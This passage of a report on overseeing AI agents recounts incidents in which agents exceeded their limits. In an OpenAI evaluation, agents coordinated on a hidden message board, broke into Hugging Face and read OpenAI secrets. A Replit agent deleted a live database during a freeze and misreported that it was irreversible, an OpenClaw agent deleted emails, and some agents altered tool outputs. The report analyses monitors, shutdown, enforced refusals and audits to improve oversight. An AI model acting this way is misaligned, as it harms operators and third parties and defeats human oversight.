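The agents used the store so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The following day, responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the store with tighter controls, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

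By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new board. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly, and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running a command on Hugging Face's systems.

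Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package store. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

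### Which part of the condition failed

| Date | Warning | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw the board and forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response | Decision |
| 27 June | Alarm about network scanning | Staff let the run continue | Decision |
| 4–5 July | Outage, then an alarm | Staff rebuilt the store and restarted evaluations | Stopping, which was incomplete |
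| 11–13 July | No alarm at OpenAI | None | Detection |
| 19 July | Alarm at 12:03 | Stopping began at 17:37 | Decision, then stopping |

On 27 June, OpenAI had two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was ample time to prevent it. Staff seem to have decided fairly quickly what to do, but if they wrongly decide to continue, early detection doesn't prevent harm until another alarm makes them reconsider. The alarm was also ambiguous, because agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to attack things and network scanning could look like expected behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

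The July outage prompted a stronger response, but that response closed only one route and left the agents with the same tasks and the same tendency to collaborate. Agents were back on the internet less than a day after evaluations resumed. A team in the company had seen the board in May and responders had traced it in June, but the people deciding whether to restart evaluations did not know about it.

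Detection failed during the intrusion itself. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The agents returned to the internet about three days before the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face, so even a fairly slow monitor could have caught the agents in time.

The alarm on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began, too late to prevent it, but the alarm could still have limited the damage inside OpenAI. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alarm, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the evaluation almost three hours later.

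### Pausing before anyone is sure

OpenAI has since connected its reasoning monitors to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour. If the paged staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff can let a run continue only if they have conclusive evidence that the alarm is false. They could still make the same mistake if they accepted "it's only the hacking evaluation" as conclusive evidence.

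On 19 July, the two limits would have required a page by 12:33 and a decision to pause by 13:03. That would have left an hour and forty minutes to stop the agents before they read the secrets. A response within an hour could also have interrupted much of the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would not have helped in Cincinnati, where the damage took a minute, so the rule cannot replace a gate for fast actions. The limits are targets, and OpenAI has not published how often its staff meet them.

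The rule still depends on a person responding. OpenAI is building software to end evaluations when paged staff don't answer, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. An automatic pause can reduce the decision time to seconds, but it also makes every false alarm more disruptive. If each of the two wrong refusals in a 500-action session paused the agent for 30 minutes, the session would lose an hour, so pauses are best reserved for severe alarms. A pause that preserves the agent's work is less disruptive than ending the run, because staff can resume it.

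An automatic pause fails if the monitor crashes, because a crashed monitor raises no alarm. The operator can guard against this by having separate software pause the agents whenever the monitor stops reporting that it is working. But a broken monitor can then halt all the work, as Claude Code's gate did when Opus 5.5 refused to answer.

### Stopping every agent

The Cincinnati agent stopped because it obeyed the word "Stop". If it had delegated part of the installation to a sub-agent, the researcher would have had to rely on it to pass the message on. A dependable shutdown uses software outside the agents to record which agent started which, end all of them together and block new ones from starting. The software also has to revoke the agents' credentials and cancel any work they have scheduled.

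Some controls on sub-agents can come too late to prevent harm. Claude Code can refuse a task when an agent delegates it, and can block the sub-agent's individual actions. But when it reviews the sub-agent's work at the end of the task, it can only attach a warning to the results, because the actions have already run.

The OpenAI agents posed a harder problem because many of them came from separate runs, had no common parent and shared only the message board. Software that followed the chain from each agent to its sub-agents would have missed most of the group. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt work by type of agent, type of workload or evaluation task.

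OpenAI's shutdown in July shows that stopping agents can take days after an alarm. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked new ExploitGym runs the same day. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm.

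Ending the agents' processes was not enough either, because key material they had left in the package store could still be used. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different unreleased model, found it and used it to regain administrator access. Some of the secrets that agents read that day were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an operator should also keep the shutdown mechanism on systems that the agents cannot reach.

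Stopping this late disrupted far more of OpenAI's work than ending one evaluation on 27 June would have. OpenAI cut much of its research environment off from the internet, removed the package store from it, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Agents sometimes try to stop by themselves, and the software running them has to let them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents, mostly from evaluations and internal tests. In 13, according to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. In another, the agent tried to stop but the software ignored the attempt. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Such a reward could have removed much of the pressure in ExploitGym.

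### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its existing tools would have caught it. It ran the Codex approval model on a set of the agents' transcripts and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. It also concluded that its current reasoning monitor would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

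Both results are plausible. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", so a competent monitor that read this should flag it. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. The test therefore cannot show how well the monitor would do on an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

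OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so a monitor could flag most of the dangerous actions by flagging nearly everything. If staff had received hundreds of alarms from ordinary evaluation runs, they might have dismissed the important one.

The approval model's result may also not carry over to normal use, where Codex sends it only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model can do harm inside the sandbox without any review by the approval model. The agents reached the internet through a package store that OpenAI had deliberately made available to them, and OpenAI does not explain whether those steps would have triggered a review. A replay also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. They were unusually persistent and might have looked for a route that the approval model didn't recognise.

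Anthropic used a better test design with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen Claude Code's gate, then retested the gate on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved gate caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. OpenAI could similarly freeze its monitor and have outsiders test it on new incidents mixed with ordinary evaluation runs. METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour, which is a different task from testing the monitor.

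If the monitor had paged staff, someone would still have had to act. A day's notice is enough to stop an evaluation, but OpenAI's staff had two weeks' notice on 27 June and let the run continue. The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI could have met the detection part of the condition by running its monitors on these evaluations. It did not test the new 30-minute rule, which would determine whether staff paused the run in time.

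## How an overseer's decision comes to be overridden

An override cancels an overseer's decision or acts against it. OpenAI's staff made a bad decision when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June despite an alarm, but they had the authority to make it. The Cincinnati agent had no authority to install software that the overseer had refused. Better information or a second opinion can improve a decision made by someone with the authority to make it. When an agent proceeds despite a refusal, the fault lies in the design that allowed it, and the operator can fix that design without improving the agent's judgement.

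### Who may reverse an overseer

The operator, or an agent the operator has designated for this purpose, may reverse an overseer's decision. The second stage of Anthropic's check does this each time it clears an action that the first filter stopped. An employee who can approve an agent's emails does not necessarily have the authority to lift a refusal by the company's security overseer. The primary agent never has the authority to lift a refusal of its own action, even if it is right that the refusal is out of date, because the overseer is there to check that agent's judgement.

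Unauthorised overrides can happen in at least four ways. An agent may let a later consideration outweigh a refusal that exists only as a message, or software may drop the refusal when it summarises a long conversation. An agent may also take an ambiguous remark as permission, or treat permission for one step as covering a more powerful one. In the two best-known examples, at Replit and with OpenClaw, the standing refusal came from a user, not an overseer, but they are still instructive because nothing outside the agent enforced it.

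### A refusal kept only as a message

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as meant to prevent any changes to live systems. During the freeze the agent deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

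The deletion went through, so the freeze was evidently not enforced by software. According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and acknowledged that an agent making changes during a freeze was a problem. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or given it too little weight. In either case, an enforced freeze would have rejected the command.

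The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Masad said that backups existed. An agent that is wrong about whether an action can be undone is a poor judge of whether to take it without asking.

### A refusal lost in a summary

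A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the surrounding software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, so conflicting guidelines are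 a less likely cause here than in Cincinnati, though she acknowledged that she might have missed one.

Meta's AI Alignment director twice told the OpenClaw agent to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer to end its processes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, the enforced stop recognised only that wording, and her phrases reached the agent as ordinary messages.

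*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation by giving a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, a similar inbox and the same prohibition. After compaction, the agent received a scripted request to carry on, which did not authorise any deletion.

| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
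| After compaction, with the prohibition restated | 13 of 100 |

The prohibition survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the prohibition was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). This supports Yue's account. But preserving the prohibition is not enough, because the agent sometimes deleted emails just after the user had repeated it (third row).

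Summaries lose prohibitions because they are written to keep the task going. They record the goal, the progress and the next steps, and leave out instructions such as "don't delete anything yet". In a broader test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the summarising methods kept an average of 17% of such constraints. Stating a constraint late in the conversation or marking it as important helped, but constraints were still not kept reliably.

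Newer models do better, though not well enough to rely on. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The two models with the largest context windows did about equally well at the tasks whether compaction came early or late, so an operator who watches only the results would get little warning that a refusal has disappeared from the summary.

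After the deletions, Yue's agent promised to write her instruction into its memory as a "hard rule". A memory file survives compaction, but the rule in it is still only an instruction, and the agent can edit it.

### Permission that nobody gave

The Cincinnati agent took "continué" as approval to install. In the inbox experiment, "continue" had a similar effect after a summary had redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent working from that summary would naturally but wrongly take "continue" as approval to delete them. People rely on context to interpret such remarks, but the agent's context may no longer contain what the speaker remembers saying.

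An agent can also take access at one level as permission for the next. Cuadros and Maiga write that in Cincinnati, each level of access inherited from the level below an authorisation that had never existed. The agent treated every failure as a technical obstacle and looked for a way past it. This is often useful, for instance when a file has moved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are also designed to look for another path after a denial. An agent is more likely to mistake a refusal for a technical failure when software reports it in the same form as a missing file.

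### Turning a refusal into an enforced rule

Cuadros and Maiga pair each control that failed in their lab with a remedy, and together the remedies amount to a procedure. In Yue's inbox, it could work like this:

1. When Yue says not to act yet, software outside the agent stores a rule that rejects every call to delete or archive mail in this inbox. The agent can read the rule but cannot edit it.
2. The agent submits an exact list of the messages it wants to delete. Yue approves the list through a separate control, and the software accepts only calls that match it. A chat message such as "continue" has no effect on the rule.
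3. The software asks again when the agent needs more power. Approval to archive a message does not cover deleting it, and approval to delete does not cover changing the account's settings.
4. Whenever somebody lifts the rule or makes an exception, the software records who did it, when, for which action and why.

The stored rule needs more than the word "no":

| Field | In Yue's inbox | Why the rule needs it |
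|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deleting or archiving any message, by this agent or its sub-agents | Delegating the job would otherwise avoid the rule |
| Author | Yue, the owner of the inbox | Determines who may lift it |
| Reason | She wants to check the suggestions first | Lets a reviewer judge whether it still applies |
| Expiry | After seven days, when the software asks her again | Stops a forgotten rule from blocking work indefinitely |

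Scope is the hardest field to get right. A rule about particular commands misses other ways of doing the same thing, as the `git push` example showed. A rule about consequences, such as "delete nothing", can cover those too, but somebody has to decide which tools delete things. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by having Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools by their descriptions and then simulating a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they should not have. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so an ordinary set might produce fewer errors, but a person still needs to check what important refusals cover.

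The author field matters because stored notes tend to lose the record of their source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of software that condenses an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the software kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how to use it. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Without such a label, a note that "the tool is not installed" could mean that an overseer forbade it or that nobody has installed it yet.

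Wang, Zhang and colleagues prompted an existing small model to list constraints as the conversation proceeds, and attached the list to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints. But the model reads only the user's messages, so it could miss a refusal that arrives from another agent through a shared file, like the one in Cincinnati. An overseer should therefore write its refusals directly into the store of enforced rules.

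*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of approval that suits the second step. The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, records who or what approved an action. The approval must come before the action and is valid only for one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs, so permission to email Alice doesn't cover a different recipient or a changed message. This also guards against a problem mentioned in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

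Such records also help prove violations afterwards. Hua and colleagues' system compensates users when an agent breaks a promise its provider has made. It could prove a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the software also recorded authorisations and other relevant facts as structured data, the share rose to 79.8%, while false positives rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

A system that asks for approval at every level can ask in different ways. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that handle money, lets actions through automatically if they pass all policy checks and asks a person to confirm those that fail one. A critical change to the policy requires a fingerprint or similar proof that the person is at the device. An agent's owner can also freeze it, which rejects all its waiting requests and blocks new actions, even after a restart. Yue's "stop" needed to persist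 in a similar way.

Direct tests of the whole procedure are lacking. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests one part, a gate for high-risk requests. The gate blocked every unapproved request, and all such requests went ahead when there was no gate. The design nearly guarantees this result, and the approvals were random signals, so the test provides little evidence about how people would use the gate.

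### AgentCity's override panel

The procedure doesn't specify who should hear a complaint that the overseer was wrong. In the case of Yue's inbox, only Yue could hear it. When the agents belong to many different people, an owner who judged complaints might favour their own agents. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a panel of human adjudicators for an economy in which agents with different owners trade services under rules written as programs on a blockchain.

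A monitoring program freezes an agent if its output departs too far from its own recent work, or if it uses too many tools or sends too many messages for one task. The program also saves the agent's context for inspection. The agent cannot unfreeze itself. Only the panel can do that, and it chooses between four rulings:

| Ruling | What happens to the task | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
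| False positive | The agent starts this step again | No penalty |
| Resume with amendment | The panel clarifies the task and the agent restarts | Small loss of reputation |
| Reassign | Another service may take over | Loses reputation and part of its deposit |
| Terminate | The whole project ends | Loses reputation and part of its deposit |

The panel can also order sanctions and amend the system's basic rules. A decision needs at least five adjudicators, though Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody with a stake in a participating agent may sit on the case. A two-thirds majority can penalise an adjudicator financially.

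The false-positive ruling, which records that the overseer made a mistake, is the most useful idea here for other operators. In many systems, a person who disagrees with an overseer can only approve the action, so the log shows a refusal followed by an approval. A reader cannot tell whether the overseer made a mistake or the person accepted a risk. When mistakes have a separate ruling, the operator can count them and adjust the monitor.

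In AgentCity, the ruling also has an immediate effect, because a false positive no longer counts towards an emergency stop. By default, about three freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole project. If deviations follow a bell curve, Ruan and Zhang expect the test for unusual output to give a false alarm about 2.3% of the time. At that rate, 200 checks within 20 minutes would produce four or five false freezes, enough to halt a project with nothing wrong. Requiring two independent scoring models to agree should reduce false freezes. Ruan and Zhang also note that an attacker could deliberately trigger harmless-looking anomalies, and they propose a higher limit for agents with good reputations.

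This is still a design. The false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the experiments were only planned when Ruan and Zhang published it. The panel's speed is also a concern because a frozen agent cannot resume until people have reviewed its case. When human reviewers of contested work do not respond, the design sends the case to a backup group and marks the task as failed if that group does not respond either. That default is safe, but it could stop a lot of legitimate work if reviewers are slow. A laboratory with one researcher and six agents needs something much simpler, perhaps a colleague who can rule on disputed refusals and a log with a field for recording that the overseer was wrong.

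### When the overseer is wrong

Making refusals binding also makes the overseer's mistakes binding. An agent can sensibly ignore a mistaken message, but a mistaken rule blocks the action at hand and every later one within its scope. Yang and colleagues' tests with vague requests showed that overseers are wrong often enough for this to matter.

A simple comparison shows when enforcement is still worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a refusal is right, H the harm that enforcing a right one prevents, and C the cost of enforcing a wrong one. Enforcement pays when

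qH > (1 − q)C.

If the overseer is right 70% of the time, H can be less than half of C. If it is right only 14% of the time, the precision calculated earlier for a reviewer when 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, H has to be more than six times C. Deleting a live database easily meets that condition. Renaming a file probably does not, so an instruction or a warning is enough. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software would then block the dangerous ones, allow the low-risk ones automatically and send the rest to a person.

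Appeals and expiry dates reduce the number of legitimate actions that a wrong refusal blocks. If a wrong refusal blocks five legitimate actions a day and stays in place for three months, it blocks about 450. If it expires after a week, it blocks 35, and if an appeal succeeds within a day, it blocks five.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested an appeal step in which a second model could clear tool calls that a first check had flagged because the task did not seem to need them. The second model wrongly cleared only 1 of 238 flagged malicious calls, and adding it did not make attacks succeed more often. However, it recovered only a fifth of the blocked harmless tasks, reducing them from 25 of 76 (32.9%) to 20 (26.3%). The second model could not see tool outputs, so it often could not verify where a detail in a call had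 come from, and it tended to uphold the flag. A reviewer that could see tool outputs might recover more tasks, but it would also be exposed to any instructions that attackers had planted there.

An appeal should require new information, such as a completed security review. Otherwise, a persistent agent can keep asking until a reviewer makes a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears a bad request 0.4% of the time, roughly the rate in that test, and each answer is independent. An agent that can ask 100 times would then have about a one-in-three chance of getting a bad request cleared.

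Expiry has a different weakness, because an agent might get past a refusal just by waiting. When a refusal expires, the software should ask whoever issued it or the operator whether to renew it, and keep blocking the action until somebody answers. Rules also need to end when the reason for them no longer applies. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts changed, agents that only added to their memories did worse than agents with no memory, while removing contradicted entries kept agents accurate. Those tests concerned facts, not refusals, but a store full of obsolete refusals would presumably cause similar trouble, and it would tempt people to switch the whole store off.

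### People who approve too readily

Appeals, expiries and requests for more power all end with a person deciding whether to approve something, and people often approve without much thought. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a plainly dangerous command. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust, and an operator should be wary of converting it into a permanent permission.

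*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Some reports had both problems. The first problem calls for fewer prompts, and the second for prompts that describe a command's effects, such as which files it would change.

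Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. A third first set their own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

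| | Every action | Model decides what to ask | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions that went ahead | 40.4% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The people with their own rules approved the most, although they saw far fewer prompts than the first group. Selection could explain part of the gap in the second row, since anyone who chose "never" saw no prompt for that kind of action. But the gap remains in the third row, which includes the actions that their rules blocked. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study cannot confirm this, and the participants had nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

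Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules decided little on their own. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. In a log, each of those approvals would look like a properly authorised decision.

Any remedy that relies on approval has a serious problem when operators are tired. One may lift an overseer's refusal with a single click, which authorises the override without anyone really reconsidering the refusal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that reduce the burden by asking for approval of a whole plan, which saves prompts but leaves the individual actions vague. Approving an exact list avoids that trade-off when the actions are similar. Yue could have approved the deletion of 200 named emails in one decision, and the software could have blocked any other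 deletions.

A request to reverse a refusal should also look different from a routine prompt. It could show who refused, why, and what has changed since, and require the operator to type a reason before the software lifts the refusal. The extra effort is tolerable only if such requests are rare, which is another reason to reserve enforced refusals for actions that are hard to undo.

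## How damage is audited after an incident

The forensic review in Cincinnati found what the overseer had missed because it looked for everything the agent might have changed. An audit with that aim has eight steps:

1. Stop the activity and preserve the evidence, including the logs, the agents' contexts and copies of the affected files.
2. Set the scope by what the agent could have changed, which is usually much more than the damage somebody has already noticed.
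3. Compare the system state before and after the incident.
4. Rebuild the timeline from every log that covers the period.
5. Attribute each change to an agent, a person or ordinary software.
6. Find out why the agent acted as it did and why nothing stopped it.
7. Repair the damage, and withdraw any access the agent gained.
8. Check the repair by repeating the comparison.

Responders need to preserve evidence before making repairs, because repairs can destroy it. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package store in July, they erased the agents' message board before the leaders of the response understood what it was. The Cincinnati overseer also made repairs too early, uninstalling the package before anyone knew what else had changed. Even ending an agent's process can lose evidence, because the recording software may still hold the latest entries in memory. Freezing the agent is therefore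 better than killing it, if it can do no more harm while frozen.

The scope of an audit depends on the agent's permissions. The Cincinnati agent could run any command open to an ordinary user, so an auditor would have to check the project's files, the agent's own instructions, machine-wide packages, stored credentials, scheduled jobs and anything it had delegated to the specialist agents. The agent could not change administrator-only files, because the operating system refused its one attempt to get administrator rights. Enforced rules therefore shorten audits as well as preventing some of the harm.

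### Comparing the Cincinnati files

Cuadros and Maiga list in a table the state of the lab's system before the incident and just after it. A diff tool, which compares two versions of a file or folder, could have produced the table's last column.

| Component | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-wide packages | No Google tool | Google tool installed | 1 added |
| Skill directories | 17 | 124 | 107 added |
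| Registry entries | 17 | 107 | 107 added, 17 removed |
| Google's cloud software | Absent | Absent | None |
| Login credentials for the tool | None | None | None |

The overseer's package list covered only the first row. A listing of the skills folder would have shown 124 entries when there should have been 17. The last two rows are also useful because they show that the agent's attempts to install the cloud software and log in left nothing behind.

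Totals alone can hide losses, so an auditor needs to identify both the new entries, A \ B, and the missing entries, B \ A, where B is the set of entries before the incident and A is the set afterwards. The registry grew from 17 entries to 107, a net gain of 90, but all 17 original entries were missing and all 107 entries were new. The directories had 107 new items and none missing.

Searching for the tool's name would not have worked well either. Only 47 of the new directories had names beginning with `gws`, the tool's abbreviation, while the other 60 began with "persona" or "recipe".

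Comparing file names does not reveal whether an agent has altered a file without renaming it. An auditor can detect such changes by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash of a backup copy. The Cincinnati reviewers confirmed that the 17 original directories were intact, though Cuadros and Maiga do not explain how the reviewers checked.

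All of this requires an earlier copy. The lab evidently had one of the registry, since Cuadros and Maiga cite a comparison of the old and new files as evidence. Without it, an auditor could still have noticed that the folder held 124 skills while the registry listed only 107. The auditor would then have known that something was wrong with the registry, but not that the 17 unlisted skills were the legitimate ones.

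The same comparison tests the repair. If the overseer had run it after uninstalling the package, the first row would have matched the original state, but the next two would not have. The forensic reviewers removed the directories and rebuilt the registry, which returned every row to its original state. But restoring files doesn't remove the cause. The lab's new "zero tolerance" policy was another written instruction, and the lab could easily have tested whether any software enforced it by asking the agent to install a harmless package.

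### From a changed file to a responsible agent

A comparison shows that the registry changed, but not when or who changed it. In Cincinnati, the shell log records both, since it contains the command at minute 4 and its output. The chat log shows that the agent had announced the installation a minute earlier, and the message files contain the refusal from six hours before that. Each log would be misleading on its own. The shell log, for example, looks like a record of an ordinary installation with technical problems.

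Merging logs works only if their timestamps are precise and the clocks that produced them agree. In Cincinnati, more precise timestamps could have settled whether the overseer found the package before the primary agent's message arrived.

Attribution is harder when several agents work on one machine. If they share an operating system account, every file they create has the same owner, and nothing in the file shows which agent wrote it. The software that runs the agents should therefore tag every record with identifiers for the agent, its session, and the agent that delegated the task.

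### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out which records help investigate each kind of cause. Its framework borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are the same wherever the agent is used, contextual factors belong to the particular situation, and cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled that situation. "Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

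| Cause | What it covers | Most useful records | Candidates in Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions, the software around the model | System documentation, change logs, logs from that software | Conflicting guidelines, no check on shell commands |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent received | User prompts, outside content, tool versions, permissions and errors | The forwarded thread, "continué", unrestricted shell access |
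| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Written reasoning, responses and actions | Taking "continué" as approval, installing despite the refusal |

The records fall into three groups. Activity logs hold all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. System documentation covers the model version, its settings and recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent asked of it, and the tool's state before, during and after. The agent's written reasoning and actions are relevant to all three kinds of cause, so they are the most valuable items to keep.

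An incident usually has more than one kind of cause, and some causes fit two categories. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category points to a fix. For example, the lab could treat unrestricted shell access as a contextual factor and remove the access, or treat the missing check as a system factor and add the check.

When records are missing, investigators often cannot tell which of two explanations is correct, even though each calls for a different fix. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories contain no activity logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or correctly identified it as outside text and followed it anyway.

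In the Cincinnati case, it is similarly unclear whether the refusal was in the primary agent's context at minute 3. Keeping refusals in permanent storage would fix the problem if the refusal was missing, but would not have helped if it was there. A saved copy of the model's complete input at minute 3 would settle this. A conversation log is not enough, because it contains what people and agents wrote to each other, which may differ from what the software passed to the model.

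Change logs can matter even when the session itself looks normal. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. An auditor with only the chat transcripts could have described the flattery but could not have traced it to the update.

### How long to keep records, and where

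An audit can use only the records that still exist when it starts. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers similarly keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation begins. They also suggest a longer initial period when agents can make purchases, help with financial decisions or do other risky work.

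A 30-day retention limit was ample in Cincinnati but would have been too short for an operator in OpenAI's position. In that case, an agent left the first known note in the package store on 12 May, and responders did not connect the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July, 69 days later. By then, a 30-day limit would have deleted the transcripts that showed how the message board began.

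Keeping all logs for years is also risky, because they contain users' private messages, passwords and documents. Anyone who steals them may do more damage than the agent did. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving full ones only to investigators who ask for them. Some business customers have agreements under which the model's developer stores nothing. These customers need to keep their own logs, or there will be no complete record of an incident.

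Logs also need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. The Cincinnati agent had unrestricted shell access and could presumably have edited any log its account could write to, although nothing suggests it did. Hua and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's agents did alter what their tool calls returned, in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed. The simplest protection is to have the software around the model send each record immediately to another machine where the agent has no account.

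This still leaves the operator able to edit the records, which is a problem if a user is claiming compensation from that operator. Hua and colleagues' insurance system deals with this by chaining fingerprints. After the nth record, Tₙ, the recording software computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. It signs the result and sends it to the user. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, so if somebody changes record 5, every fingerprint from the fifth onwards stops matching the user's copy. Before each tool call, the software also sends a fingerprint of the call it is about to make and waits until the user's program has stored it. The operator therefore cannot run a command and quietly leave it out of the log.

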